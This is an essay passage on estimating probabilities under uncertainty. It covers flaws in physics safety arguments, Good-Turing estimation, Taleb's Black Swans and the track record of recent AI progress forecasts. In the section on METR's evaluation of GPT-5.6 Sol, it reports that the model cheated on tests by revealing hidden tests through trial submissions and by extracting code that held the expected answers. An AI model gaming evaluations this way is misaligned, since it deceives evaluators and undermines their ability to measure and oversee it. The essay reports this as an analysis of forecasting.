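
Retraction rates give some evidence about the chance of a flaw. In a large database of biomedical articles, journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. But some retractions are for misconduct rather than error, and biomedicine may be more error-prone than physics.

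Ord and colleagues base their estimate of arithmetic mistakes on hospitals, where staff get a drug dose wrong about 1–2% of the time even though a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts have more time to check, so the suggested rate for them is one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results had errors, most of them from rounding or copying.

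"Probing the Improbable" sorts flaws into three kinds, according to whether the calculation, the model or the underlying theory is wrong. A calculation error in a search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very long lists. The model was wrong in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the loss of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

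A long argument gives more chances for error. One influential study of an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), put the danger below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong.

This kind of safety argument had a gap. Physicists had reasoned that accelerator collisions were safe because natural collisions in space are often more violent and the Earth is still here. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions often destroyed planets, every living observer would be on a planet that had survived.

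There is much less evidence for estimating the chance of catastrophe *if the argument is flawed*. Ord and colleagues suppose that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. They calculate that the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They think assuming so low a figure without a substantial argument is overly bold.

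But most mistakes in a long calculation change the answer somewhat without reversing it. For example, after Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the gap, they put the danger below one in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier limit. When an argument for safety fails, a reader should return to what she would have believed without it. For a disaster that needs several unlikely physical assumptions, that probability could be far below one in a thousand. The formula shows that one in a billion is too confident if the argument is the only evidence, but it can't show that one in a million is right.

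Adding arguments reduces the danger of relying on one. A 2008 safety study of the LHC by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons why any black holes it made would not endanger the Earth. First, they should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic-ray collisions would have been trapped long ago in the Earth and other bodies, which still exist. Third, if black holes could shed their charge without evaporating, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each have an independent 1% chance of failing, all three will fail one time in a million. If they also share an assumption that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the combined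 chance of failure is about one in a thousand.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

Past surprises can suggest how much probability to leave for new ones. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a problem of this sort while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. Someone who has sorted a sample of items into kinds can estimate the chance that the next item will be of a kind she hasn't seen:

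chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of items seen)

If an engineer has sorted 200 breakdowns at power plants by cause, and 12 causes appear exactly once, the chance that the next breakdown will have a new cause is about 12/200, or 6%. The estimate comes from treating one of the 200 breakdowns, picked at random, as if it were the next one. Its cause would be new to somebody who had seen only the other 199 if none of them had the same cause, which is true for 12 of the 200.

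The estimate assumes that every item, including the next one, is drawn independently from the same unchanging population. That may be roughly true of a breakdown at another coal plant, but not of one at the first fusion plant, where 6% would probably be too low.

The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the breakdowns. It is 100% if she describes each one in so much detail that all 200 are unique, and 0% if she sorts them only into "human error" and "equipment failure". Nor does the estimate measure how much damage an unfamiliar breakdown would do.

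The history of technology fits these assumptions poorly. There has been only one such history, and treating it as a sample of one item, seen once, gives a useless estimate: a 100% chance that the next will be of a new kind. A forecaster can divide it into separate inventions, but they aren't independent draws, since computers alone made thousands of others possible. The population also changes over time. For example, no record of machine failures before 1950 could have included a computer virus.

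She can still use the method for a rough answer to a narrower question. She could collect 40 old forecasts that went wrong and sort them by the main reason, such as a war, a cheaper rival or an unsolved technical problem. If ten of the reasons appeared only once, she would start with a 25% chance that the next failure will have a reason not on her list. That may be too high, because historians like unusual stories, but at least it wouldn't rest on her own confidence in the list.

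### Leaving room for new hypotheses

Philosophers of science face the same problem with theories. In 1970 Abner Shimony discussed what he called the catch-all hypothesis, that none of the theories anyone has proposed is true. A scientist can give it some probability, but she then has trouble learning from evidence, because updating on an observation requires knowing how probable each hypothesis made it. Nobody can calculate that if the truth is something no one has thought of.

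Suppose a test reactor keeps losing heat. An engineer gives a 45% chance to turbulence in the plasma, 45% to a fault in the magnets, and 10% to a catch-all for causes she hasn't listed. She then takes a measurement whose result had a 1% chance under turbulence and a 0.1% chance under a magnet fault. If the result also had a 1% chance under the catch-all, the probability of the catch-all rises from 10% to 17%. If it had a 50% chance, the probability rises to 91%. She can't say how likely turbulence is without estimating that chance, but turbulence is now ten times as likely as a magnet fault whatever estimate she uses. Both of her listed explanations also made the result surprising, which is a good reason to look for a third.

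The obvious way to give a newly proposed theory a probability is to take it from the catch-all. John Earman objected in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that each new theory would then start with a lower probability than the one before. If the catch-all begins at 10% and each new theory gets half of what is left, the tenth starts at 0.01%, even though nobody has any reason to think it worse than the first.

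Economists and philosophers call the discovery of possibilities one hadn't considered awareness growth. Under reverse Bayesianism, a rule Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that the first fusion plant will confine its fuel with magnets and a 40% chance that it will use lasers. If she then hears of a third design and gives it 10%, the others drop to 54% and 36%, which is still a ratio of 3 to 2.

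The rule is sensible when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are, but it often does. If the third design depends on a powerful new magnet that would also improve ordinary magnetic plants, she should raise the probability of magnets relative to lasers. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson criticise the rule on such grounds in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), and discuss how people can expect their awareness to grow without knowing what they will become aware of. A forecaster who has added a new design to her list three times in two years should expect to add another, and leave more probability for it than someone whose list hasn't changed in twenty years.

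### Is it better to stop estimating?

Taleb thinks much of this effort is a mistake. He calls the bell curve a "Great Intellectual Fraud" when people apply it to social and economic life, because it leaves out the large deviations that matter most yet makes them think they have tamed uncertainty. Since nobody can predict Black Swans, he recommends that people make themselves robust to their own errors, limit their exposure to harmful surprises, and seek out beneficial ones. For example, an inventor who tries many cheap experiments loses little on each failure and could gain enormously from one success.

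Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from finance. He describes an investment with a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It loses $10.20 on average, but someone who makes it 34 times has about an even chance of never seeing a loss. The hedge fund LTCM had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own capital, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its investments would have wiped it out. Anyone who knew those figures could have seen that the fund was fragile without knowing the probability of a Russian default.

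Taleb also argues that some disasters happen because people don't expect them. If officials had taken the threat of hijackers seriously before September 2001, airlines would have fitted locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened in that form. This is a reason to list more possibilities, since a forecast that prevents a disaster is more useful than one that comes true. Taleb admits that prevention goes unrewarded. In his story, the legislator who makes airlines lock their cockpit doors loses office for wasting money, because nobody learns what the doors prevented.

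His account of invention is much weaker. He claims that almost no important technology came from design and planning, but the atomic bomb and the Moon landing both did.

People also can't limit their exposure to every risk, so they need at least rough probabilities to decide where to start. A town with money for one project might have to choose between strengthening its dam and building an asteroid shelter. Either disaster could kill everyone in the town, so it needs to compare how likely they are. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho were absolutely certain that they had solved its problems before it collapsed in 1976. Even this crude figure would have been enough for them to see that certainty was unwarranted.

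*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the more general reply to the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. It compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. When a decision can't wait, doing nothing is also a choice, and people have to decide with whatever imprecise and disputed probabilities they have. Taleb could answer that a made-up number is worse than none if it persuades a fund to borrow 26 times its capital. That is a fair complaint about one precise number, but it doesn't apply to a wide range with some probability set aside for errors in the model.

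Forecasters can also use the term "Black Swan" to excuse any failure. Taleb writes that just about everything of significance might qualify, and because the label depends on the observer, forecasters can apply it to whatever they missed. Taleb refused to apply it to the Covid pandemic, which epidemiologists had warned about for years. A forecaster can guard against this excuse by writing down, before the outcome, her list of reasons and the probability she leaves for anything else. If she regularly leaves 5% and reasons outside the list decide 30% of her forecasts, she can't excuse her errors as Black Swans.

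## How recent forecasts of AI progress turned out

Since 2021, forecasters have recorded many probabilities for AI progress, and some of the outcomes are now known. Forecasters often underestimated progress but sometimes overestimated it, and those who forecast only one year ahead gave intervals of nearly the right width. The reasons forecasters wrote down suggest several causes for the errors, of which absurdity bias is the hardest to establish.

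### A mathematics test in 2021

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH consists of high-school competition problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in subjects from high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them. About 60 to 70 people on Hypermind, a forecasting site, gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

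| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score when the contest began was 6.9%, and the forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025.

Steinhardt had thought even that too optimistic. He wrote in 2021 that 80% by 2028 would fit the forecasters' trend but "still just seems wild to me". At least one person told his group that the MATH test was pointless because AI was so far from being able to do it. By August 2023 a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had scored 84.3%, though by running code, which the contest's rules didn't allow.

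The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. One participant, Eli Lifland, thought a wider distribution might have included the MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety had no limit on the width of its distribution, and gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

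However, the size of the MATH error depended on luck. The 50.3% came from the model Minerva, whose makers published the result on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

A forecaster could have allowed for a jump in scores, even though nobody could have predicted the day it would happen. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on an older language test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Suppose a forecaster had given an 80% chance to a score below 30% and spread the other 20% evenly between 30% and 60%. Her median could still have been close to 12.7%, but her 95th percentile would have been 52.5%, so her 90% interval would have contained the result.

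### The second round

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score by then was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he judged that the combined forecast on Metaculus had done about as well as his own. He ranked the Hypermind forecasters last because the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution.

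He had criticised their MMLU forecast as too low before the result was known. Their median forecast after a year of work was 72.5%, but he calculated that researchers could probably already reach 74.2% by combining two existing models.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and expected only some of them to occur, but most did. He had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He had also overlooked that the next model to set the record might be worse than Minerva in some respect. That model was trained on far less specialised mathematical text. His distribution was wide enough to allow for these mistakes, and he concluded that forecasters should leave room for "other" possibilities.

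*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated. But two questions are too few to establish calibration, and Steinhardt warned about the small sample.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022 called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 people a total of 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. Some were experts on one of these threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

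By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
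| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the results were closely related, because better language models raised all the scores. At the other extreme, suppose AI could reach olympiad gold only if it also did this well on the other three tests. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters still did badly, but their record is closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

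AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad also surprised people who expected fast progress. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had discussed a bet on a similar question. A reader's worked example in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* uses odds between Christiano's probability of 8% and Yudkowsky's of 16%. Even Yudkowsky, who was betting on AI, seems to have thought success by 2025 was unlikely.

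In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, which were 32 and 60 times too high.

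The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters on all of these questions. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may just be more hopeful about the technologies they work on, so the experts' better AI forecasts don't necessarily mean that they saw something outsiders missed. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

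Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat trend extrapolation.

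### Forecasts for a single year

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half the participants expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was unusually open to rapid change.

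Some people also gave 80% intervals. The last column shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
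| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 702 of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, a hit rate of 77%. That is close to the intended 80% and far better than in most laboratory studies of general-knowledge questions. But the people who gave intervals may have been more careful than those who skipped them, and the survey supplied the starting values. There were also only seven outcomes, so if revenue had been $16 billion, dozens of misses would have been hits. The OSWorld hit rate may also be out of date, because Epoch AI later raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%.

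Forecasters' written reasons help explain the larger errors. On Cybench, Epoch AI found that some forecasters had discussed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity contests might look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters noted that companies were working hard to raise their scores, and that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they are well above the minimum.

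Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the SWE-bench score stayed so far below 90%. It doubted that faulty questions were the reason, since other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. But OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system can pass only about 84% of them just by writing correct code. The forecasters who predicted 88% may therefore have misjudged the test more than they misjudged AI.

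Revenue was the largest miss in the survey. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Even from that total, the doubling or tripling that many forecasters expected in a year would have given at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average penalty for these forecasts under the log score is 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 for answering 50% each time. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and they seem to have been right.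 But they underestimated models' ability to give useful help to people with basic training, which OpenAI's definition also covered.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups' forecasting scores on the AI benchmarks didn't differ significantly. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views about threats to humanity by 2100. The 2026 review recommends tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, partly to find out whose longer forecasts deserve more weight. Such questions are worth asking, but so far the answers have given little help in judging longer forecasts.

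### Ranges that couldn't all be right

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, found signs of overprecision without waiting for any outcomes. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions. Half were yes-or-no questions, and for the other half, readers gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest.

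Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reports that at most half of the ranges for this question could be right, whatever happened. If five people answer 60–80% and five answer 90–100%, for example, no number lies in both ranges, so at least five people must be wrong. He could check this for the full set of answers by counting how many ranges contained each possible value. If even the most popular value lies in only half of them, no outcome can give a hit rate above 50%. Anyone who had no idea could have answered 0–100%.

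A low hit rate on one such question doesn't prove that people are badly calibrated. A group with a hit rate of 50% on one range question and 100% on 14 others would have an overall hit rate of 97%. Carlini's stronger evidence is that he saw the same overconfidence on every question. This still doesn't show which people were overconfident, because someone who gives a narrow range may know a lot, or whether the group as a whole expected too much progress or too little.

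Carlini's questions concern 2027 and 2030, so their deadlines hadn't passed by October 2026, but some ranges may already be wrong. In February 2025, he thought a new OpenAI model, o3, would probably beat more than 90% of participants in a programming contest. The question is about the best result achieved by the deadline, and that result can only rise. If the o3 result counts, every range that ended below 90% is wrong.

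AI Digest's forecasters did much better than Carlini's readers, which is surprising because both surveys relied on volunteers interested in AI. AI Digest asked about a date one year away and told people the current values. Carlini's readers had to look two to six years ahead, and he noticed that people held strong opinions, with some expecting mass unemployment and others thinking language models were a fad. The longer horizon may have made his readers' errors larger without leading them to widen their ranges enough to match.

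### Surveys and panels of experts

Older surveys show that experts haven't always underestimated AI progress. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that a check some years later found only one 90% interval that had failed. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat people at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. Another check found that AI had reached ten milestones by its date, compared with the nine the experts had expected. These results are impressive, but some of the intervals run for decades and can't be fully checked yet, because so far they could have failed only if the milestone arrived before the interval began.

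Researchers in a later survey forecast one milestone less accurately than those in the first, although they had six more years of AI history to draw on. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in mid-2022, they thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write one, a few months later.

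Metaculus forecasts haven't consistently underestimated the pace of AI progress. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. It also cites a 2023 analysis that found forecasts on some AI questions were less accurate than Metaculus forecasts in general.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, may provide the most useful new record of forecasts. Its members include leading AI scientists, economists, policy experts, technical staff at AI companies and superforecasters (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of the superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or done very well on a public forecasting site. Because the panel answers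 new questions regularly, researchers will be able to see how the same people change their minds.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a report on the panel's fourth round of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This judgement is interim, since many of the panel's questions are about 2030 or later.

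One of the panel's best-known questions describes several possible states of AI in 2030 and asks what share of the panel will say that each one fits best. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" progress scenario was 23%. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected. The two are different, because an expert could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of her colleagues to say that it has.

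Even questions about the near future can be hard to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task AI can complete. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best systems had already reached about that level. If AI improves faster than METR can write harder tasks, the largest forecasting errors may be impossible to measure precisely.

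AI Digest also ran a survey for 2026. Nobody can score it properly until the year ends, so the 2025 survey is still AI Digest's only completed test.

### What caused the errors

Some forecasters started from old information. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had scored 50% at about the time they answered. Steinhardt thinks the AI experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time. AI Digest's revenue question had a milder version of this problem, because its starting figure was several months old. Forecasters can easily reduce this kind of error by looking for the latest result before they answer and asking what researchers could achieve by combining existing methods.

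Failure to extrapolate explains only some of the misses. It probably contributed to the one on Cybench. But the best MATH score was still about 7% the day before Minerva, so extending the trend would have missed that jump. The AI Risk Spectrum gives a similar example from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect little progress for years. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the same version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. When a system gets nearly every answer wrong, its score doesn't show how close it is to solving the problems. Many revenue forecasters did extend the trend, and their forecasts were still far too low.

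The evidence for absurdity bias is mainly reactions that people recorded before the outcome. Steinhardt called a high MATH score "wild", and someone else thought the test was too hard to be useful. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for olympiad gold also looks like a response to something that sounded far-fetched. Carbon capture and cheap hydrogen, which both groups overestimated, were familiar from years of government plans and company announcements. This pattern fits the idea that people underestimated the stranger outcomes, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they knew too little about recent AI research and believed too much of what they read about climate technology.

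Absurdity bias is a poor explanation for the AI Digest results. People who thought machines might outperform every human worker by 2030 were unlikely to reject a forecast because it sounded strange, and a fast-growing company earning $30 billion doesn't sound strange. They also expected the public to worry about technology far more than it did. Their written reasons were mostly about trends, the difficulty of the tests and what companies would choose to publish. These reasons don't rule out absurdity bias, because someone who finds an outcome ridiculous may still give a respectable reason for doubting it, and only a few dozen people explained their answers. Nobody asked the forecasters in any of these studies to rate how strange each outcome sounded.

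Chance also played a part, as the date of the Minerva result shows. The AI Digest forecasts for FrontierMath also depended on whether they were made before or after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30% below the final score, and the median of the later ones was about 10% above it.

Raising every AI forecast by the same proportion would therefore be a mistake. If someone had seen the results for MATH and doubled every increase that AI Digest's median forecaster predicted for 2025, their forecasts would have been more accurate for Cybench (89%) and revenue ($27.3 billion) but less accurate for the other five measures. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have been 104%, which is impossible.

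## When an interval is too wide, and how to act on a wide one

A forecaster who has seen how often narrow intervals miss may make all of hers very wide. She will seldom be wrong, but nobody can plan around an interval that includes almost everything, and she may have ignored evidence that supports a narrower one. For a technology with no precedent, though, even a well-judged interval can run from a few years to a century, and people still have to decide what to do.

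### What extra width costs

We can use the log score to calculate how much extra width worsens a forecast's score. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve. If she states a bell curve with the right centre but the wrong standard deviation, her average penalty increases.

| Stated standard deviation | Added penalty |
|---|---|
| One third of the right one | 2.90 |
| Half | 0.81 |
| Correct | 0 |
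| Twice | 0.32 |
| Three times | 0.65 |
| Ten times | 1.81 |

A distribution that is too narrow lowers a forecaster's expected score more than one that is too wide by the same factor, so a forecaster who is unsure should choose a wider one. If she thinks her typical error is equally likely to be one year or three, her best bell curve has a standard deviation of about 2.2 years (the square root of the average of 1 and 9), slightly more than the two-year midpoint. But she shouldn't keep widening it indefinitely, because a distribution ten times too wide lowers her expected score more than twice as much as one that is half as wide as it should be.

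People often make an interval too wide by spreading probability evenly across the years. A forecaster might give each of the next hundred years a 1% chance of being the year the first 100-megawatt fusion plant opens. Next year then gets 1% even if nobody has started building a plant, and 2120 is as likely as 2045. Her forecast ignores construction times, the state of the research and everything else she knows, although it sounds modest.

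### From 13 hours to 11,400

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with an interval too wide to be of much use. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it used its trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

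| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Thirteen hours is less than two days' work for a person, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Getting from one to the other takes almost ten doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the rate METR reported in 2025, the interval covers nearly six years of progress.

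To estimate a time horizon, researchers need tasks long enough for the model to fail some of them. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so it had little evidence to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR gets the more useful-looking interval of 5 to 40 hours by treating a model that cheats on a task as unable to do it honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

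METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust, but it still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and couldn't fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so outsiders can't fully check it. It is still a good example of how to treat a very wide interval. The 11,400 hours came from one damaged set of data, and METR had other reasons to think the true figure was far lower. Someone who adopted 13 to 11,400 hours as a forecast interval would ignore those reasons.

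### A wide interval around the wrong centre

A forecaster can also use a wide interval to hide a bad method. Yudkowsky argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he debates mostly imagined versions of other forecasters.

According to Yudkowsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a human brain does about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. When challenged in Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec says that his estimate of the brain could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but that this is only ten years of progress in computing, so his range is 2000 to 2020.

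That range allows for errors in the one quantity Moravec had measured. Yudkowsky says the date also depends on how fast people learn to build AI and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had no estimate of either. Yudkowsky compares this with noticing that a brain uses 20 watts and predicting AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Adding thirty years on each side would not make that forecast credible.

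Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, and when someone could afford it. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, the report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Its 80% interval therefore began in 2031 and ended some time after 2100. Yudkowsky thought the alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty would only give the report more authority, and that Cotra should instead have concluded that the method didn't work.

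He also denied that the errors were equally likely in both directions. Researchers keep finding ways to do the same things with less computing power, so an estimate of how much AI needs based on today's methods will probably be too high. A forecaster who knows which way she is likely to be wrong should shift her interval rather than widen it equally at both ends.

Defenders of the report replied that its calculation was closer to a limit than a best guess. If people can afford to build AI by one very expensive route in 2052, someone will probably have built it by then, whether by that route or a cheaper one. This is a good answer if the expensive route would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. The defenders also thought he was unfair to Moravec. If human-level AI arrives by 2040, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 will look far better than the common view then that the subject wasn't worth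 thinking about. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky has his opponents object that he can't call the report's dates both uninformative and predictably too late. He concedes that they are partly right, and says he thinks the method tells us very little and, separately, expects AI sooner.

Alexander later wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the report was right about a lot, including the current AI boom, but that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He said current opinion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Most of that range falls inside the report's interval, so the interval's width helped. But anyone who relied mainly on the report's central date got a poor forecast, as Yudkowsky had warned.

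### Is a broad distribution a neutral default?

Yudkowsky invented another character, Humbali, to voice an argument that he says he meets often. Humbali thinks Yudkowsky expects AI too soon and asks, "what if you're wrong?" Humbali argues that a forecaster who might be wrong should be less certain and spread her probability more widely, towards maximum entropy. Humbali takes this to mean moving the median later.

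Yudkowsky answers by taking this further. Humans have gone about 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might expect to wait about another 50,000. That forecast is much wider than Humbali's, but it implies roughly a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to admit is overconfident.

The same thing happens over shorter periods. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the next hundred years gives the next decade 10%, while one who spreads it evenly over the next thousand gives it 1%. The second forecaster is less specific about the date but much more confident that the technology won't arrive in the next decade, which may be the period that matters to the person asking.

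Humbali then says that the most uncertain view anyone can have puts the median thirty years away and spreads the rest of the probability over a century, since a wider or narrower distribution would be too confident about the next thirty years. Yudkowsky replies that this is just another guess, and that Humbali has no right to call it the base rate everyone else should fall back on.

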